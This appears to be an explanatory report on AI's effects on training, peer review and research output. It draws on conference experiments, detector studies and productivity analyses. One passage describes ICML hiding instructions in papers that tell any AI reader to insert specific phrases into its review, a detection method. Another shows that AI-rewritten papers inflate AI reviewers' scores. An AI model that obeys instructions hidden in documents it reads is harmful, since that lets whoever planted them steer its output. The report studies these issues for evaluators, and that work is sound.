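| Ide | Beginners who miss a place with a top expert become just as skilled elsewhere | Where beginners first work, and how well they later perform without AI |
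| Afrouzi and colleagues | Beginners who do fewer kinds of task become competent just as quickly | Variety of work and time to independent practice |

Garicano and Rayo's ratio is the easiest to estimate, because many firms already record what their staff bill. A law firm could compare the billings of its fully trained lawyers with those of its least experienced lawyers whose work is still better than AI's. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever AI improves, because lawyers would then need more experience to outperform it.

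Applying Ide's model requires records that follow people between employers, and Ide acknowledges that studies of junior hiring don't yet track where displaced beginners go. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of remote jobs, already uses data on 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Similar records could show whether beginners who would once have joined leading firms now join weaker ones.

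Research on recessions suggests that a weaker first job can have lasting effects. Ide cites a study by Oyer, in which economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and went on to produce less research. In Spain, young people who happened to get a first job at a larger company earned more for years afterwards. But the effect of a weaker first job may be smaller now, because beginners can learn from AI tutors that people in past recessions didn't have.

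### What subsidies and repayment contracts would do

In the example where the ratio was 1.5, the firm refused to train because it would spend $900,000 and get back only about $810,000. Yet the trainee's later career would be worth about $2 million, valued at the start of training. Unless another career would pay nearly as well, refusing to train wastes far more than the $90,000 the firm would lose by training.

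A repayment contract would let the trainee cover that $90,000 out of later earnings. Kellogg Insight describes one form, in which trainees agree to accept lower pay for a long period after they qualify. If such promises were fully enforceable, the firm would also have no reason to release its knowledge slowly. In practice a trainee might leave, and a contract strong enough to prevent this could trap the trainee with a bad employer. The firm could also take the money and teach badly, because courts can't easily check whether it has passed on tacit knowledge.

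A government subsidy of $90,000 would have the same effect on the firm's decision. But if the government can't tell which firms would have trained beginners anyway, it will subsidize many of those too. Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which Silicon Continent offers as a model, refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Firms could instead share the costs through a consortium, but this would reduce free-riding only if the firms most tempted to poach also joined.

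The other two models call for different subsidies. In Ide's, every beginner already has a job, so paying firms to create more junior posts would not solve the problem. The money would have to go to junior posts with the best experts, which officials might identify by how well each firm's former trainees do. Repayment contracts would help here too, because beginners could use them to bid for those posts.

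They would not help much in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, since one beginner's offer can't change what a whole industry automates. The best policy in the model taxes the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizes spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax on all AI could discourage managers from creating the work that beginners learn from. But the best policy would be hard to apply, because a firm may use the same AI system for both purposes and would gain by telling the tax office that it was creating new tasks.

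## Assess what AI does to peer review

Peer review checks research, and junior researchers learn to judge other people's work partly by reviewing it. A paper often has three or four reviewers, who suggest improvements and recommend whether to publish it. Most large experiments with AI in reviewing have taken place at AI conferences. In computer science, conferences publish full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. At these conferences, a senior researcher called an *area chair* reads each paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

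An evaluator should measure five things:

| What to measure | How | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that reviewers report | Some reviewers object to everything |
| Useful feedback | Specialists judge whether each criticism is correct and important | Longer reviews look better |
| Independent judgements | How often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem | Everyone should notice a glaring flaw |
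| Reviewer time | Minutes per review, from a log | Authors and area chairs may spend longer reading |
| Skill of new reviewers | Errors they catch without AI, at the start and a year later | Weaker reviewers may have quit |

AI doesn't have to be perfect to improve on human reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read papers containing nine planted major errors and found about three on average. Decisions also depend on who reviews a paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

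### A ban compared with limited use

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised experiment on AI policy in peer review. It was run at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. The experiment compared a ban on AI at every stage of reviewing with a policy that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors could insist on the ban. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the other 15,191 under limited use.

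ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under limited use. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, so limited use could have lowered the acceptance rate by up to 2.7 points or raised it by up to 1.7. On a scale from 1 to 6, scores averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under limited use. Reviews were 7% longer under limited use.

The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, and compared their reviews of the same papers. Scores again hardly differed, and reviews under limited use were 5.5% longer. In the first comparison, area chairs rated reviews under limited use slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. They did not rate them higher in the second comparison. Length is a poor sign of quality, since an earlier experiment cited by Kim, Deng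 and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

A conference choosing between these two policies can use the results directly. They are much weaker evidence about AI itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway. Under the limited-use policy, 91.5% had used it, and 36.5% had done something the policy forbade, such as asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

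The formula for randomised encouragement, which divides the difference in scores by the difference in AI use, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The difference in scores between the two groups of reviewers was almost zero, with a range from −0.07 to +0.07. According to the survey, the policies changed AI use by 69 percentage points (91.5 − 22.5). Dividing by 0.69 gives a range for the effect of using AI of about −0.10 to +0.10, which is still small. But software that detects AI-written text classed 48% of these reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under limited use, a difference of only 13 points. Dividing by 0.13 gives a range from about −0.5 to +0.5, and an effect of 0.5 could easily decide whether ICML accepts a paper.

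Neither figure for AI use is reliable. The survey relied on volunteers and covered all reviewers, including those who had asked for a particular policy. The software may classify a polished review as AI-written. The formula also treats all AI use as the same, although a reviewer who secretly used AI under the ban may have used it differently from one who had permission.

Acceptance rates can also stay similar while decisions get worse. If AI led reviewers to accept some flawed papers and reject some sound ones, ICML could still accept 27% of submissions. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers caught more errors, and it couldn't show what would happen if AI wrote the reviews.

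It also did not measure reviewers' time. In the survey, 76% of reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time, and 12.5% said reviewing had taken longer. Reviewers may misjudge how long they spent, so a conference with its own reviewing software could log the time instead. The conference should also ask authors and area chairs how long they spend reading.

NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that should give better evidence about the effect of AI itself. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work alone, talk freely to an AI model inside the reviewing system, or get more structured guidance for using the model. The system records the conversations, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the reviewers' assignments. NeurIPS had not published results by early December 2026. The same person may review some papers with AI and others without it, so anything they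 learn from the AI could carry over to their unassisted reviews and make the difference look smaller. Reviewers could also use another chatbot without telling anyone.

### How many reviews does AI write?

Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) tested Pangram's detector and four others on reviews written with different amounts of AI help. Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and flagged none that people had written alone. But it labelled as AI-written 3.1% of the reviews that people had written and AI had only polished.

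That error rate alone can't explain most of the 21%. Suppose every reviewer who wrote their own review then had AI polish it. If the true share of AI-written reviews is *t*:

0.983 × t + 0.031 × (1 − t) = 0.21

This gives a *t* of about 19%. A larger doubt, which Saha and colleagues raise, is that the "fully AI-written" estimate probably includes reviews in which the reviewer supplied some of the content. Their human reviews date from 2017 or earlier and may have been in the detector's training data, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Another detector, which also picks up AI editing, flagged close to 45% of reviews from the same conference. Evaluators should therefore not compare figures from different detectors as if they measured the same thing.

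An error rate that hardly affects an estimate for a whole conference can still harm many people. If reviewers polished 75,000 reviews with AI, a 3% error rate would lead to 2,250 false accusations.

ICML used a method with far fewer false alarms. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any AI that read it to put two particular phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never write both by chance, and a person checked every match. They found 795 violations of the ban, about 1.5% of the reviews it covered, and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible or their co-authors. That rate is far below what the survey suggests, because a reviewer could avoid detection just by rewriting the AI's text. A conference can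 use hidden instructions to catch careless rule-breakers, but should not use the number caught as an estimate of AI use.

### AI feedback on reviews

ICLR tested a more limited role for AI in 2025, when it gave reviewers automated suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar) reports that the organisers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and the system delivered it for 18,946. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, but 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

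Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, so the researchers may partly have been rewarding length. The authors' replies are better evidence. They averaged 48 words longer for reviews randomly selected to receive feedback, whether or not the reviewer revised them, which suggests that the feedback led to more discussion. The feedback didn't detectably change which papers ICLR accepted, but this doesn't count against the system, which was meant to improve only how reviewers explained their judgements.

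### AI as an extra reviewer

The AAAI conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The AI checked each paper in stages, ran code to test some of the mathematics and criticised its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

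In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors and raising new points. They rated the AI reviews lower for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 49% of responding reviewers and area chairs agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch.

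People chose whether to answer the survey, and they knew which reviews came from AI. A bigger problem is that every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the extra review improved decisions. Only 14% of the responding reviewers and area chairs said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. AAAI could have learned more by withholding the AI review from a random tenth of papers.

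Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from AI and human reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. The AI made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but more of its correct ones were important and well supported. The researchers limited the AI to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. This limit probably helped the AI because it could leave out its weaker points.

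Newer results are even more favourable. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT at *BMJ Open*, but editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can help authors improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

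Still, AI may be changing what reviews cover. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews at two AI conferences have become longer and more fluent since chatbots arrived. Reviewers now summarize more and give less attention to originality and to whether others could repeat the work. Submissions and reviewers also changed over those years, but the researchers saw a similar pattern when they compared reviews written with and without apparent AI help.

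### Leniency and polish

A reviewer can criticise papers well and still judge poorly which ones deserve to be accepted. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences. At ICLR, reviews with signs of AI help gave higher scores, by 0.25 points on a 10-point scale for papers that people seemed to have written alone and by 0.63 points for papers with signs of AI help.

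After accounting for paper quality, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, which made AI seem to favour its own writing. They also had AI write entire reviews, and these gave good and bad papers much the same rating. People who used AI for their reviews avoided much of this problem, probably because they still made some of the judgements themselves.

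The ICML experiment found no such leniency, perhaps because its limited-use policy didn't allow AI to judge papers. Reviewers who choose to use AI may also be more generous even without it, which could affect Sharma and colleagues' comparison but not the randomised one. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A rise of 0.25 on ICLR's scale is roughly 0.14 on ICML's, which is outside ICML's survey-based range but well inside the range based on detection software.

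*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) shows how authors could exploit AI reviewers. The researchers gave an AI model 60 ICLR papers and AI reviews of them, and asked it to rewrite the papers without running new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across several models and prompts. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

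Some rewrites may have made a paper clearer, but many changes just added cautious or emphatic words, and some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The test compared AI scores before and after rewriting, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers would have been swayed less. A conference that plans to use AI scores should run the same test on its own system and include human reviewers. AAAI avoided the most direct version of the problem by not asking its AI for scores.

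### Why three similar reviews are worth less than three independent ones

Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.78

Now suppose all three rely on the same AI, so that nine times out of ten they either all notice the flaw or all miss it. The chance falls to:

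0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.44

The area chair gets three reviews in both cases, but the three similar reviews catch the flaw hardly more often than one would. They could also do more harm than a single review, because three favourable reports look like strong evidence.

The same applies to scores. If *r* is the correlation between reviewers' errors, *n* reviews are worth this many independent ones:

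effective number of reviews = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three reviews whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 3 / 2.8, or about 1.1, independent reviews. Two excellent reviewers will often give similar scores because both are right, so agreement between scores alone doesn't show that a conference has lost independent judgement.

### Measure whether reviewers raise the same problems

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measures similarity by listing the distinct problems in each review and matching them:

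overlap = number of problems raised in both reviews / number in the shorter list

If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and two are the same, the overlap is 2 / 5, or 40%. Counting shared problems works better than comparing wording, since two reviewers can use similar phrases about different problems.

At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews raised about as many problems as before, but a third review added only 5.5 new problems to the first two, down from 6.1. Someone responsible for thousands of papers should notice that change, even though an individual author probably would not.

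Some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI, because overlap between reviews that a detector didn't flag also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. But when Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, pairs in which both were flagged overlapped 4.5 points more than pairs in which neither was. An unusually obvious flaw can't easily explain that difference, because all the reviewers had the same paper. The comparison still doesn't prove that AI caused the overlap, since reviewers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The overlap figures also depend on the AI model used to match the problems. Three other models gave different levels of overlap, but overlap rose between the two years with all of them.

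Experiments in which AI writes whole reviews find much more similarity. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and others of 1,404 conference papers. Eight AI models together agreed with human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Between them, the models left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Some of those criticisms may have been wrong, though, and the study gave no credit for problems that only the AI models found.

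Better design can reduce the similarity. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper along different paths. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with at most 0.25 for most other AI systems and 0.43 for human reviewers. Conferences could also keep human reviews independent by having people submit them before seeing an AI's.

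### Plant errors in papers

Most of these studies compare AI reviews with human opinions, which may be wrong. Planting errors in papers gives researchers a known answer to check the reviews against. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so combining different systems can help a lot even if AI reviews tend to be alike. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information that the paper needed. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

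Results also depend on how people use the AI. AAAI's staged system caught 64% of 783 planted errors, while the same kind of model caught 43% when given a single request for a review. In Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older open models caught 12% of 145 errors, or 22% when told to check the paper's claims against its results. These models gave papers average scores of about 7 out of 10, whether human reviewers had scored them 3.4 or 6.8. The percentages from different tests aren't comparable with each other, or with the *BMJ* reviewers' three out of nine, because some errors were harder to find than others.

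A journal or conference can run its own test to find out whether AI helps its reviewers:

1. Choose papers too recent to have been in the AI's training data, and get the authors' permission. Tell reviewers that some papers in the study contain planted errors.
2. Plant about six errors in each paper, including omissions. Ask other specialists to confirm that a careful reader could find them.
3. Randomly assign reviewers to work alone, to use AI from the start, or to use it only after submitting a first review.
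4. Have specialists who don't know the groups count the planted errors that each reviewer found, and check whether the reviewer's other criticisms are correct.
5. Compare how often two reviewers in the same group miss the same error.

The last step measures independence directly. If two reviewers each miss 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same 36% of errors, but that rises to 60% if their misses always match. Even reviewers working alone will share some misses, because some errors are harder to find, so the journal should compare pairs who used AI with pairs who didn't.

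A very obvious error could also distract reviewers from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this with four errors per paper. AI reviewers caught an error about 5 percentage points less often when the most obvious of the other three was blatant rather than clear, but the difference could be due to chance. Leaving out blatant errors is safer, and they reveal little about a reviewer's skill anyway.

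Suppose reviewers working alone catch 30% of errors, and the journal wants to detect a rise to 45%. By the formula for comparing two proportions, each group needs about 160 chances to catch an error. Careful reviewers tend to catch more errors of every kind, so the six results from one person are not independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the required number doubles to about 320, or 54 reviewers per group. A large conference could easily recruit that many, but a small journal would probably need to join with others.

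### Do reviewers themselves get better or worse?

None of these trials and pilots tested reviewers again later without AI, so they can't show whether AI helps people learn to review or prevents them from learning. Many reviewers are still beginners. In the ICML survey, 37% of those who gave their position were PhD students. Predictions about reviewing skill differ. Some respondents to AAAI's survey feared a long-term decline, while Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest skill could improve if AI compared junior reviewers' work with a good example and showed them what they had missed.

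Earlier attempts to train reviewers give little reason to expect quick gains. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no clear effect of training, mentoring or feedback from editors, though the trials varied widely and many participants dropped out. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time, even without AI. A conference that tests its reviewers before and after adopting AI therefore needs a comparison group.

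It is easier to show that help improves a review than that the reviewer learns from it. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained beginners using an online checklist spotted missing information in reports of medical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. But it tested how well the beginners did with the checklist, not what they had learned.

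*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a small planned trial that comes closer to what an evaluator needs. Fifty students from one laboratory will first submit their own review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. Equal time matters because people often find more problems on a second reading even without help. Another review without AI several months later would show whether the students had learned anything from the feedback.

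ICLR may already have useful data. It chose reviews for feedback at random in 2025, so chance partly decided how much feedback each reviewer got. Researchers could compare people who wrote the same number of reviews that year and check whether those who got more feedback wrote better reviews the next year. However, this would measure the effect of only a few pieces of advice, and some of the later reviews would include AI's work.

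A supervised test with planted errors would avoid that problem. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers identify faults. A conference could randomly assign new reviewers to a year with or without AI feedback on their drafts, then have both groups review unfamiliar papers without AI. If those who had feedback catch more errors, the conference could offer it to all new reviewers. If they catch fewer, it should have beginners review some papers alone before giving them the tool.

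## Separate research output from research capacity

A research field's *output* is the papers it produces. It also produces *knowledge*, meaning findings that are true, new and understood by people who can use them. Its *capacity* is its ability to produce its next researchers.

An AI tool can increase a laboratory's research output while reducing its research capacity. Suppose a biology laboratory has AI analyse its data. The laboratory publishes twice as many papers, and more of its findings are true because the AI also spots statistical mistakes. But its doctoral students, who used to learn by analysing the data, now graduate without having done it. A second laboratory has students analyse the data first, then uses the same AI to criticise their work. It trains more people who could run a laboratory but publishes fewer papers, so a university that counted papers would reward the first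 laboratory instead.

### How many more papers do researchers write with AI?

The best-known estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025), which analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. A program looked for signs of AI in the abstracts, and the researchers counted someone as an AI user from the month of their first flagged abstract. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, AI users then posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

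*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a serious criticism of this method: it produces similar rises where AI had no effect, because authors whose output is already rising are more likely to be counted as AI users. The criticism comes from *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026), which goes further and shows that the method produces a rise even if nobody's output is changing.

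Suppose a researcher posts two papers in some months and none in others, with no trend, and the program flags papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper can't contain a flagged paper, and a month with few papers is the likeliest to contain none. It is therefore a poor month on average, and the ordinary months that follow look like an improvement. If the program flags a share *p* of papers, and papers arrive at random, the false rise is:

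false rise = 1 / (1 − p) − 1

A program that flags 15% of papers would show a rise of 18% even if AI did nothing.

Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis and found a rise of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with rules that cannot detect AI. When they counted people as "AI users" from their first abstract containing an ordinary word ("data", "paper" or "find"), the average rise was 45%. When they assigned the flags at random, it was 35%. They also ran the original kind of detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed and found a rise of 12%. *PNAS* has since published the criticism, according to RITM, Renault's research centre.

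The original team replied in August 2026. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the false rise is real but argue that it explains only part of their result. They estimated the rest in several ways, including these:

| Method | Rise among AI users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the detector with random flags that mark the same share of papers | 13% | Still dates AI use from the first flagged paper |
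| Take people flagged in 2023 and compare their output in early 2024 with early 2022 | 17% | No comparison group |
| Compare AI users with a group that includes people who began using AI later | 7% | The later users' own gains pull the estimate down |

When the team counted only clearer signs of AI, the first two figures rose to 20% and 25%. On data from before ChatGPT, the last two methods found almost no effect. Researchers who use AI probably post more papers, but the rise looks closer to 7–25% than to 36%. The figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same way of dating AI use, so they are probably too high as well.

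Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused even the smaller rise. Someone with a backlog of results to write up has more reason than others to start using AI. But the study's data end in June 2024, and AI can now do far more of the research itself, so the effect today may be larger.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The original study found the largest rises, of 43% to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI probably helps people who write in a second language, but if the detector flagged 25% of one group's papers and 10% of the other's, the false rises alone would be 33% and 11%.

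A university studying its own staff can avoid all this by dating AI use from something other than their papers, such as the day it bought them AI licences. It can't rely on authors to say when they used AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose AI use, and that disclosure makes readers rate a paper lower.

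### Do more papers mean more knowledge?

Some evidence now supports Lovén's opinion that AI weakens the link between competent-looking output and real competence. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of the writing in each paper's abstract. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to an AI conference showed the same reversal. Publication is an imperfect sign of quality, but an editor who judges papers by their sophisticated prose would now sometimes pick the weaker ones. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations instead, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI helps most.

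Some extra papers add no new finding. Wang and colleagues cite a check that found 411 of 3,465 studies based on an American health survey effectively repeated others. They also describe an automated system that wrote 166 complete papers about AI. In 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, the average score was 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11% of the papers averaged six or more. Counting papers would still credit the system with 166 contributions, though more capable systems may already write much better papers.

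A field can narrow even when its papers are good. Hao and colleagues published the largest study in *Nature* in January 2026, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Castellacci and colleagues report its finding that scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations. But the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. AI-assisted work moved towards the areas with the most data.

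The first two figures compare different people, and scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive or better funded to begin with. AI methods also spread through the sciences well before ChatGPT, so none of the four figures measures the effect of chatbots.

Individual scientists may be reading more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. The field as a whole could still be narrowing if AI draws all scientists towards the same topics.

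The variety formula for a junior lawyer's cases also works for a field's topics. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers, 20 on each of five topics. With AI it publishes 200, with 100 on the topic that has the most data and 25 on each of the others. Variety falls from 5 to 3.2, although every topic gets more papers than before. An evaluator who finds that a field has narrowed should therefore also count the papers on each topic, because a topic with a smaller share of a larger total may not be getting less research.

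### A global experiment with AI feedback

AI might build capacity by giving researchers the criticism that others get from colleagues. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested this with 31,020 arXiv preprints from 2024, whose authors worked in 133 countries and regions. They randomly chose about half of the papers and emailed their authors a link to an AI-written review, title suggestions and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

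Over the next month, papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions, a rise from about 4.0 per 100 papers to 4.5, or roughly 78 extra revisions across 15,542 papers. These figures include authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. Revisions rose by about 20% among authors early in their careers, authors with shorter records of cited work, and papers from outside English-speaking countries. There was no clear effect among more established authors or papers from English-speaking countries.

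This is causal evidence that AI feedback can reach people who may have few colleagues to ask. Some authors may have revised only because an email reminded them of the paper, although the researchers saw signs that the extra revisions changed content more than wording. Nobody tested whether the revised papers were better or whether authors became better at finding their own mistakes. Over the following year, authors in the feedback group used slightly more AI in their abstracts, which could mean they had found a useful tool or were handing over more of the writing.

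A single email is unlikely to change anyone's skill measurably, but a year of feedback might. The kind of trial that would suit new reviewers could also measure the effect of that feedback on early-career authors.

### When AI proves the theorem

AI is producing substantive research in mathematics. In 2026, it proved major open theorems, including the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls the release a watershed in the history of mathematics, but adds that the papers are very badly written, that they fail to credit other people's work properly and that some are wrong.

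A few weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration about this kind of work, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

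The medallists describe how the proxy used to work. A famous problem usually needed a new idea, so a solution was a sign that somebody had one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems partly for the skills students would develop by working on them. The medallists fear that if AI results come out faster than people can absorb them, mathematics will have more theorems while ideas stop passing from one mathematician to the next. They offer no measurements of this, and it is too early for any to exist.

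More than 7,000 people signed within days, but several mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have long hired people by counting their papers. Doğan argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. A count of theorems was therefore a doubtful measure of a mathematics department even before AI.

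In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully absorbed, and that people don't mourn the navigation skills that GPS replaced. The comparison suits people who only use theorems, but it suits mathematics departments less well because they also have to train people who can tell whether a theorem says what it should, as the committee on the Yang–Mills proof had to do.

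Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving, since many good mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. Gowers also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had settled it over 200 years earlier. The attempt failed, but it led Gowers to a pattern in the differences between powers that made later lessons much easier. A solved problem can evidently still teach someone who doesn't look up the answer, so AI's proofs need not deprive students of practice. But supervisors will find it harder to get students to spend months on a problem when they can look up the answer in a minute.

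Calegari offers a precedent from 1983, when the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced that a decade of intense work had produced a complete classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. The announcement was premature, and other mathematicians took another two decades to finish one missing case. Interest in the subject declined anyway because its famous problem seemed solved, although rich questions remained. This happened without AI, so a field can lose recruits simply because someone has solved its best-known problem. Calegari wants departments to hire people who rework AI's proofs so that others can learn from them, and who find the questions that the proofs leave open. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit that mathematicians have received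 for new proofs.

### What a doctorate still shows

Castellacci and colleagues worry about never-skilling among doctoral students, which they call *capacity depletion*. They doubt that calculators are a reassuring precedent, because AI can do the reading, analysis and writing that make up most of a doctorate. But they don't conclude that students should avoid AI. They cite two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learning to program did equally well on average with and without AI. Once again, those who asked for explanations understood more than those who asked for solutions.

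*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) describes a similar gap among people who already program. In an experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers, AI more than doubled how much of a task the typical participant completed. But the typical score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Alimena, a particle physicist, concludes that working code is now weaker evidence that a researcher understands an analysis.

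Research teams also seem to be dividing their work differently. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied the statements of who did what in 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was mainly in teams whose members had never worked together. The study had no data on who used AI, so something else may have caused the change. If the change continues, a student might do only the data cleaning on three papers instead of helping with every stage of one, or might do a whole stage alone and learn it better. Universities can already track how work is divided, because the statements sort contributions into 14 standard roles.

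*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) argues that a mathematics thesis can no longer certify its author's competence on its own. An original theorem used to be good evidence of technical skill, persistence and judgement. Now a student with little expertise may get a sophisticated argument from AI, yet need years of training to find a subtle mistake in it. This weakens the evidence even for students who never use AI, since a reader can't tell how they produced the thesis.

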